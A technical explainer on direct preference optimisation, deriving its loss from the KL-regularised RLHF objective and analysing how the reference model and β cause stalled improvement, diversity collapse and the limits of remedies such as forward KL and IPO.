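# The reference model in direct preference optimisation: stalled improvement, lost variety and the remedies tried

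## How preference training is tied to a starting model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between pairs of answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the early versions of ChatGPT. Both methods reward the model for answers that people prefer and discourage it from moving far from a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the model with which training began.

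It is hard to decide in practice how tightly to tie the model to its starting model. A tight tie may stop training from bringing any improvement, while a loose one may lead the model to repeat the same few answers or produce incoherent text. The mathematics of the tie is short, and most of the later disputes stem from one of its steps.

### Answers as a probability distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. The product of those probabilities along an answer is the probability of the whole answer:

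$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token. So for each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a "policy", and "the policy" below means the model being trained. The model generates an answer by sampling from this distribution, so ten answers to the same prompt may differ a great deal or hardly at all.

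Before preference training, developers usually put the model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of example answers that people wrote or selected. This gets the model to follow instructions. However, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that SFT treats an invented fact and an unusual synonym as the same sort of error, and that it pushes the model towards the poor examples in the data as well as the good ones.

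Comparisons get around some of this. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen ($y_w$) and the other as rejected ($y_l$). Such labels are cheap, and also noisy: in the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. A model of preferences therefore has to be probabilistic, and the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a preference depends on the difference between two scores:

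$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2.2 has a 90% chance. Because these probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. DPO relies on this fact.

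### The objective and its penalty

RLHF starts by fitting a reward model, a network that outputs a score for an answer, to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry. It then trains the policy to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

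averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they separate, and β sets its weight, so a larger β means a tighter tie. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A divergence of 10 nats means that the policy's answers are, in the geometric mean, about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. That sounds extreme, but an answer contains many tokens and small changes multiply.

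Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed why the penalty is used. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Without the penalty, the model continued every passage printed in the paper with the same line of gibberish, which includes "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. The team also tried a bonus for entropy, which rewards spreading probability over many answers, but this only made the gibberish vary from sample to sample.

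The classifier had learned from real reviews, so its scores meant little for text unlike them. Without a constraint, a policy that maximises the score will end up producing such text, a problem known as reward over-optimisation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this as the reason for the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, labellers judged only the style, so the task relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

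The KL divergence generally changes when its two distributions are swapped. The objective uses the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's answers. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the reference's answers. Suppose the reference gives two answers to a prompt, each half the time, and the policy only ever gives one of them. The reverse KL is then log 2, about 0.69 nats, and the forward KL is infinite. If the policy instead keeps both answers equally likely but gives a third answer, which the reference never gives, once in a hundred draws, the reverse KL is infinite and the forward KL is about 0.01 nats.

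The penalty in RLHF is therefore severe when the policy produces new kinds of answer and fairly mild when it loses old ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual labels, calling reverse KL "mode-seeking" because it favours a few high-reward answers and forward KL "mode-covering" because it spreads probability over all the plausible ones. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that reverse KL is called mode-seeking because answers with zero probability under the policy contribute nothing to it. The paper also describes cases in which a fit by reverse KL fails to concentrate, so the label describes only a tendency. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) stresses a practical difference, which is that estimating the reverse KL takes fresh samples from the policy, while estimating the forward KL needs only samples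 from the reference.

### The best possible policy

The objective has an exact solution. Putting both terms under one average and taking out a factor of −β gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values summed to 1. They sum to something else, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so divide by that:

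$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term with $Z$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. (*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives the argument in this compact form; Rafailov and colleagues write out a longer version.)

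Each answer's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In an invented example, three possible answers, A, B and C, have rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| | A | B | C | Mean reward | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
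| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Optimum, β = 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.55 |

At β = 5, even the optimal policy barely differs from the reference model. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy gives answer C almost every time, even with no error in the reward or the optimiser. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. β then sets how much the evidence weighs against the prior. An answer with zero prior probability keeps zero probability however high its reward.

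Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, since the sum runs over every possible answer. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by repeatedly sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the policy, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO implementations often split the penalty over the tokens of an answer and add the reward only at the end. The procedure is computationally demanding and can be unstable. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory at once for RLHF, against two for DPO.

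### From the optimum to the DPO loss

DPO runs the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The term with $Z$ is still impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share it, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference in terms of two language models. Replace the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ by the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, fit it to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood, and the result is the DPO loss:

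$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad u(y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The implicit reward of an answer, $u(y)$, is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference's probability for that answer. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Writing the reward in this form does not reduce the set of preferences the method can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference gives every answer a nonzero probability, each reward function has an equivalent of this form that differs from it only by a shift that depends on the prompt.

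At the first step the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, whatever β is. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This weight starts at β/2 and shrinks as the margin in implicit reward grows, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on the updates. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a naive variant without this weighting produced degenerate text.

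β now has a second job. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the same symbol that weighs the penalty in the RLHF objective scales the margin in the DPO loss. Take pairs on which nine labellers in ten favour the chosen answer. To match that rate the margin must be log 9, which means that training has to shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of $9^{1/\beta}$. With β = 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the factor is 81. With their default of 0.1 it is about 3.5 billion. (For answers of a few hundred tokens this is less absurd than it looks.)

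### A penalty with no term of its own

The DPO loss contains no KL divergence. There is no average over the policy's answers anywhere in it, only log-ratios for the two answers in each training pair. Rearranging the margin makes this plainer. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the logarithm of the policy's odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same quantity for the reference. Then

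$$\text{margin} = \beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

The reference model contributes one fixed number per pair of answers, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) argues that when the reference assigns both answers about the same probability, this number is close to zero, so the reference hardly affects the loss and developers could drop it.

Suppose the reference gives the chosen and the rejected answer 0.3 each and leaves 0.4 for everything else. One policy moves them to 0.4 and 0.1, and another to 0.04 and 0.01. The ratio is four to one in both cases, so the loss is the same. But the second policy has put 95% of its probability on answers that appear in no training pair, and the loss does not depend on which ones. Song and colleagues prove the point with an example that has only three possible answers, two of which the reference can produce. A policy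 can match the true rewards of those two almost exactly and still give some probability to the third, which makes its reverse KL infinite. They conclude that the penalty from which the loss was derived holds only on the distribution of the training data.

Song and colleagues trained two small models with DPO to summarise Reddit posts and measured reverse KLs of 45 and 69 nats from the reference. When they added an explicit KL penalty, estimated on fresh samples from the policy, the figures fell to 27 and 49, and GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the resulting summaries more often than before. In the original DPO paper's experiment on positive film reviews, however, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL, so the indirect constraint worked well there. The results probably differ because the film-review pairs were sampled from the reference itself, whereas the Reddit pairs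 came from a mixture of models and human writers, which leaves more room for the policy to drift where no pair constrains it.

Because DPO's implicit rewards are log-ratios against the reference model, the margin can be positive even when the policy is more likely to give the rejected answer than the chosen one. Suppose the reference model is a hundred times as likely to give the rejected answer. If training shifts the odds tenfold towards the chosen answer, the margin is positive, but the policy is still ten times as likely to give the rejected one. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) discuss this gap in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They also see the dependence on the reference as a possible limit on performance, because training penalises deviation from a model that is typically the SFT model it is supposed to improve.

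### Stagnation, collapse and their measurement

That ceiling is one cause of stagnation, where further training brings little or no gain on held-out evaluation. Stagnation can also set in over repeated rounds of sampling, labelling and training. Loosening the tie to the starting model instead risks two kinds of collapse. In diversity collapse, repeated samples for one prompt become nearly the same in meaning, even when each is good by itself. In generation collapse, the text breaks down, for instance into endless repetition of one token. The GPT-2 experiment without a penalty produced both at once, but a model can lose variety and stay coherent, for example by telling the same excellent joke every time.

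The usual measure of quality is the win rate, the share of prompts for which a judge, either a person or another language model, prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare summaries with human-written ones and reported win rates of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO. GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 67% to 70% of one set of comparisons, depending on its instructions, while the humans agreed with one another on 65%. Many later experiments use AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to general instructions with GPT-4's own. Its length-controlled version adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

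The value of a win rate depends on what the judge looks at. In 2019, human labellers preferred Reddit summaries from a model trained by Ziegler and colleagues to human-written reference summaries 96% of the time. The model was copying whole sentences from the posts, which made its summaries accurate and quick to check.

For mathematics and code, where a program can verify the answer, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. It reflects both quality and variety. For example, a model with a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt would score 50% on pass@1 and 99.9% on pass@10. A model that always solves the same 60% of problems and never the rest would score 60% on both.

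Variety is harder to measure. Distinct-n divides the number of different sequences of $n$ words in a set of answers by the total number of such sequences. It takes little compute but measures only wording. Embedding measures are meant to compare meaning. An encoder network turns each answer into a vector so that answers with similar meanings lie close together, and the score is the average distance between pairs of answers, commonly one minus the cosine similarity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), for example, reports scores for each prompt from the encoder Sentence-BERT on tasks ranging from summarisation to code.

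The Vendi score, from *The Vendi Score* (2022), uses the same kind of similarities but returns an effective number of different answers. Arrange the similarities between $n$ answers in a matrix, divide by $n$, and take the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which sum to 1:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score ranges from 1, when all the answers are identical, to $n$, when they are all completely dissimilar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026).

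Variety in wording and variety in meaning can change in opposite directions. In an invented example, a model answers the prompt "What could I do on Saturday?" three times before preference training and three times after. The similarity between any two answers is 0.2 before training and 0.9 after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | You could read a novel. | Go for a morning run. |
| Sample 2 | You could bake a cake. | Try jogging around the park. |
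| Sample 3 | You could visit a friend. | Put on trainers and jog. |
| Distinct words / all words | 9/15 = 0.60 | 15/15 = 1.00 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Vendi score (maximum 3) | 2.89 | 1.34 |

By distinct-1 the later model is as varied as a model can be. It has one suggestion left, and it is to go running.

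## Theory of a single round: what the constraint permits and what it fails to protect

Suppose that training goes perfectly, so that the reward is right and the optimiser finds the best policy. The sum $Z(x)$ in the formula for that policy drops out on dividing the probability of one answer by that of another:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

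After training, the odds between two answers equal their odds under the reference model multiplied by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. No other answer affects these odds. Physicists call a distribution of this form a Boltzmann distribution, and β is its temperature. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) finds the same form in control theory from the mid-2000s and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

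Take an invented prompt with three possible answers. A and B are equally good, and C is better but rare under the reference.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.563 | 0.282 | 0.155 |
| Optimum, β = 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.943 |
| Optimum, β = 0.01 | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ | 5.8 × 10⁻²² | 1.000 |

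At β = 1, a perfectly trained policy still gives the best answer, C, less than one time in six. At β = 0.1, it almost always gives C. C becomes as likely as B at β = 0.46 and as likely as A at β = 0.28. A stays exactly twice as likely as B at every β, because their rewards are equal and the exponential factor in their ratio is 1. No value of β therefore makes all three answers equally likely.

The rule also holds for groups of answers that share a reward. If every phrasing of one suggestion has a reward of 1.5 and every phrasing of another has a reward of 1, then at β = 0.1 the odds of the first suggestion over the second rise by a factor of 148, while the odds among the phrasings of each suggestion stay the same. A policy can therefore lose variety in meaning while keeping its variety in wording.

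### Collapse as the correct solution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper for the ICLR conference of 2026, conclude from the ratio rule that loss of variety is no accident of training. Since a policy's shortfall on the objective is β times its reverse KL from $\pi^*$, every gain brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$, and if $\pi^*$ puts nearly all its probability on one answer, a policy that does likewise has solved the problem correctly. In the example at β = 0.1, a policy that gave A, B and C a third each would score 0.133 below the optimum. (The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that this depends on having the KL penalty in the objective, which isn't the case in all reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

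GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution multimodal if every answer with a high reward also has a high probability. They find that with common settings the optimum usually isn't multimodal. One reason is that an answer's probability depends exponentially on its reward divided by β. If the reference gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a common value in reinforcement learning on language models, the optimum makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely. DPO normally runs with a much larger β, and at 0.1 the same gap changes the odds by a factor of only 2.7. But the reward gaps inferred from human choices with the Bradley–Terry model are often much wider than 0.1. For a preference that nine people in ten share, the gap is 2.2, which at β = 0.1 gives the same factor of 3.5 billion as in the DPO loss. Errors in the reward are magnified in the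 same way, so if a reward model scores one of two equally good answers slightly higher, the other can become extremely unlikely.

A different problem arises when rewards are equal, as in mathematics and code, where an automatic check typically gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong one 0. Among correct answers, the optimum then keeps the reference's odds whatever β is. If the reference gives a correct but unusual proof a thousandth as often as the standard one, that proof is still a thousandth as likely after training. Lowering β doesn't change this, because the penalty's weight affects only the balance between answers with different rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the effect of β on that balance in a small simulation where one good answer had reward 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and another had reward 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The ratio rule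 predicts that the optimum switches from the first to the second at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

They also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, in most cases 1, which the model already produced more often before training. The theory explains the direction of the bias, but it explains the complete collapse only if the model produced 1 overwhelmingly often from the start, since with equal rewards the optimum would keep the original odds. Chance differences early in training, which then reinforced themselves, probably contributed to the collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, adds reward to good answers that the reference model rarely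 gives.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward. In this account, the KL term only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning to do so. The two papers agree on the mathematics. Average reward is highest when all the probability is on the best answer, and only the KL penalty favours spreading it.

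### Why a forward KL penalty does not cover every good answer

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual labels for reverse KL ("mode-seeking") and forward KL ("mode-covering"), which suggest swapping one penalty for the other, come from a different problem. When a single bell curve is fitted to data with two humps, no perfect fit exists, and the choice of divergence decides whether the curve settles on one hump or stretches over both. A language model is flexible enough to represent both humps. Fully minimising either divergence would therefore reproduce the target exactly, so the result depends on the target's shape.

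A forward KL penalty changes that shape. The objective becomes the mean reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, and setting its derivative to zero, with a multiplier Λ to make the probabilities sum to 1, gives

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\Lambda - r(x,y)}, \qquad \Lambda > \max_y r(x,y)$$

when the reference gives at least one of the highest-reward answers some probability. Answers with equal rewards share a denominator, so they keep their reference odds here too. As β shrinks, Λ moves down towards the highest reward, and the best answer's denominator goes to zero while the others' do not. The three answers from before come out as follows.

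| | A | B | C | C under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 0.553 | 0.276 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.059 | 0.824 | 0.943 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

The forward penalty makes concentration far more gradual but doesn't prevent it. At β = 0.01 the policy still gives B six times in a thousand, whereas under the reverse penalty B has practically vanished. Under the forward penalty, the probability of an inferior answer falls roughly in proportion to β rather than exponentially. GX-Chen and colleagues' main conclusion, that both penalties tend to favour a single region, obscures how large this difference can be. The forward penalty protects answers that the reference already gives often, whether good or bad, and does little to protect good answers that the reference rarely gives.

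Training with a reverse KL penalty amounts to a reverse-KL fit to $\pi^*$, but GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with a forward KL penalty does not, in general, amount to a forward-KL fit to any fixed target. This is another reason not to carry the old intuition over. A true forward-KL fit to $\pi^*$ would be supervised fine-tuning on samples from $\pi^*$. No one has such samples, although some methods approximate them by filtering the policy's answers for high reward.

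Other researchers still blame the divergence for collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes it to reverse KL's tendency to reinforce the first high-reward answer found in training, and Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, describe the choice of divergence as a powerful tool for keeping variety. These views conflict less with GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis than they seem to, because that analysis compares the end points of perfect training. Real runs stop well short of those end points, so the path training takes also affects the result.

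### A positive probability can be negligible

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They train two language models against each other, one to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and the other to catch them, and they penalise both for moving away from their starting models. In an appendix, they prove that under this penalty the optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference does, since $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference probability by an exponential, which is always positive. A corollary, headed "Avoidance of Mode Collapse", states that the model cannot collapse to a deterministic distribution or one that leaves answers out.

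The proof is correct and compatible with everything above. At β = 0.01, answer B has probability 5.8 × 10⁻²². A model producing a billion answers a second would give B about once in 55,000 years. According to the same appendix, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward answers as the penalty weight goes to zero.

A slightly stronger statement shows how much protection there is. Since $Z(x)$ can't exceed the exponential of the highest reward over β,

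$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \ge \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(-\frac{r_{\max} - r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With β = 1, an answer whose reward is 0.5 below the best keeps at least 61% of its reference probability. With β = 0.1 the guaranteed minimum is 0.7%, and with β = 0.01 it is about 2 × 10⁻²². So the penalty preserves variety when β is comparable to the reward gaps, but the best answer then gains little probability. Full support is also a weak guarantee for a language model. Its last layer normally turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so apart from rounding every token has a positive probability, even in a model that has collapsed by any practical standard.

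### Direct preference optimisation with unanimous labels

All of this assumes that the rewards are finite. DPO infers them from preferences, and Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that under Bradley–Terry, if everybody prefers one answer to another, the difference between the two rewards must be infinite. The ratio rule then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero for every β. The constraint therefore weakens as preferences approach certainty.

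This can happen even when people's preferences aren't unanimous. Suppose that 80% of people prefer one answer, and a dataset contains three labels for the pair. There is a 51% chance that all three labels favour the majority's choice, making the data look unanimous. Data with a single label per pair always look unanimous. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) find that some public preference datasets have only one label per pair, and show that with one pair per prompt, the policies that minimise the DPO loss on such data are independent of the reference model.

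The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$, which falls as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. Conflicting labels on the same pair would stop the growth, because a large margin gives the minority label a very high loss. Without conflict, each update pushes the chosen answer further ahead, with a weight that shrinks but never becomes zero. β still affects how far the policy has moved at a given point in training. A loss of 0.01 corresponds to a margin of 4.6, which requires the odds to shift by a factor of about 100 at β = 1 and about 10²⁰ at β = 0.1. β therefore matters if a developer stops early, although it does not affect the limit that training would eventually approach.

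Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO on a policy that was a table of three probabilities, initially equal. The data contained three comparisons, in which *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c* and *a* beat *c*. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged to always giving *a*, for every β they tried. They also report that the probability of an answer that never wins a comparison goes to zero. This may be the more common problem in practice, because a dataset covers a tiny part of the space of answers and many of the answers in it appear only once. A perfectly good answer may therefore lose all its probability because its only comparison was with a slightly better one.

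They suspect that RLHF is less vulnerable because its reward models underfit. Fitting unanimous labels exactly would require infinite rewards, but a network with some regularisation and limited training time outputs finite ones, and the KL penalty still works when rewards are finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. However, a language model trained with DPO, unlike the three-number policy, shares its parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs presumably limit one another's effect to some extent.

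### A bounded reward

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) as a remedy in 2023. They begin with a general objective in which the reward is an increasing function Ψ of the probability that an answer beats an opponent's answer, averaged over the opponent's answers. If Bradley–Terry holds, setting Ψ to the log-odds, $\Psi(p) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$, recovers RLHF and DPO. Log-odds have no upper limit, and a rise from 99% to 99.9% counts almost six times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%, which is an odd description of what people want from a chatbot.

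IPO uses the identity function, $\Psi(p) = p$, so an answer's reward is its chance of winning against an opponent's answer. The opponent is usually the reference model, as in the account of IPO in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so by the ratio rule no preference, however strong, can multiply the odds between two answers by more than $e^{1/\beta}$. If two answers are equally likely under both the reference and the opponent, and everybody prefers the first, their chances of winning are 3/4 and 1/4. The optimum then gives the first answer a probability of $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, which is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. DPO's solution gives it probability 1 at all three values of β.

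The derivation of the loss follows DPO's for a while. Define the shift $h$ as the change in log-odds between the chosen and the rejected answer, which is DPO's margin divided by β:

$$h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

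The target is $1/(2\beta)$ because the loss counts every labelled pair twice, once in each order. The label is 1 with the winner first, which gives a target shift of $1/\beta$, and 0 with the loser first, which gives a target of no shift. The total squared error is smallest halfway between these two shifts. If the policy overshoots that point, the loss rises again and pulls it back, which the DPO loss never does.

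For a single pair with many labels, the best shift has a simple form in both methods. If a share $p$ of the labels favour one answer, DPO multiplies its odds against the other by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$ and IPO by $e^{(2p-1)/(2\beta)}$. At β = 0.1 the factors are:

| Share of labels for the favoured answer | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 80% | about 1 million | 20 |
| 90% | about 3.5 billion | 55 |
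| 100% | infinite | 148 |

The same β imposes a much tighter constraint in IPO than in DPO, so a fair comparison would tune β separately for each method, although no choice of β makes DPO's last entry finite.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can reach zero loss on a pair of answers and still leave them in the wrong order, because it bounds how far the policy shifts from the reference. At β = 0.1, if the reference is more than 148 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the preferred one, the perfectly trained policy is still more likely to give the rejected answer. Ratios this large are not unusual for answers of a few hundred tokens. The bound that keeps IPO from moving the policy too far on weak evidence can therefore also keep it from correcting a strong bias in the reference.

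*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO also fails to fix the problem that answers outside the training pairs cause in DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that IPO has a single solution, but their proof requires the comparisons to cover everything the reference model can produce, and no text dataset comes close to that coverage.

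### When the reference is already right

Hu and colleagues add a case in which even exact optimisation makes the policy worse on some prompts. Suppose the reference already matches human preferences on these prompts, meaning that if 60% of its answers are A and 30% are B, people prefer A to B two times in three. A developer would want training to preserve the policy's behaviour on these prompts while improving it where the reference is poor. Hu and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that if DPO, IPO or any of a broad family of related losses achieves that improvement, it also makes the policy worse on the prompts where the reference was ideal.

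For DPO, the ratio rule explains why. A reference that matches the preferences has probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$. The optimum multiplies these by $e^{r/\beta}$, so training raises each probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales them to sum to 1. This counts the preferences twice, once through the reference and once through the reward. At β = 1, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At β = 0.1, the first answer takes 99.95%. Hu and colleagues trained a three-answer policy on preferences generated from those same starting probabilities, with β = 0.00001. Both DPO and IPO converged to the most popular answer alone. IPO's bounded reward therefore restores the effect of β, but a small β can still eliminate variety.

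Whether a matching distribution is the right goal depends on the use. Most people asking a factual question would happily take the best answer every time, but when someone asks for a baby name, the other 40% of answers have some value.

### The assumption of an unrestricted policy

The derivation of DPO also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over answers. It finds the best such policy and then substitutes the model in training for it. A real model cannot represent every distribution, and developers restrict it further by stopping training early or by using weight decay, which penalises large parameters. Hu and colleagues prove that under such restrictions the policy that minimises the DPO loss can differ from the one that maximises the RLHF objective, even when RLHF has the true reward. This is because the two objectives share the same unrestricted optimum but can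 rank other policies differently, which matters when the restrictions exclude that optimum.

To test this, Hu and colleagues trained three-answer policies on each objective and added an identical penalty to both, as a stand-in for weight decay. The two methods produced practically the same policy with no added penalty, but the policies diverged considerably as the penalty grew. An experiment with three answers gives little indication of how large the gap would be in a real language model, but the result raises a problem for the usual justification for DPO. On data with one label per pair, DPO without restrictions ignores the reference. Early stopping and similar measures keep the policy near the reference, but under those measures the proof that DPO solves the RLHF problem no longer applies. Hu and colleagues accept that DPO often works well, and attribute this to how its loss behaves in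 actual training, which only experiments can establish.

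## Theory of repeated rounds: a fixed reference stalls, a moving one concentrates

Whether a second round of sampling, labelling and training can improve on the first depends, in theory, on what has changed in between.

The formula for $\pi^*$ contains the reference, the rewards and β, but not the policy from which training started. So if a developer keeps all three the same and starts round two from the result of round one, both rounds have the same optimum. If round one reached it, the gradient is zero from the first step of round two. In the earlier example, A and B have a reward of 1, and C, which the reference gives 10% of the time, has a reward of 1.5. At β = 1, the ideal policy gives C 15.5% of the time, regardless of the number of rounds.

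New information about preferences can change this. Suppose the first round's labels undervalued C, at 1.2 instead of 1.5. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy in the first round produces C 45% of the time. If better labels then correct the reward, the optimal policy in the second round produces it 94% of the time. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses such rounds with the reference fixed at the initial model. Each round's preferences give a tighter bound on the estimate's distance from a fixed target. At best, such rounds reach the policy that perfect labels would have produced in a single round.

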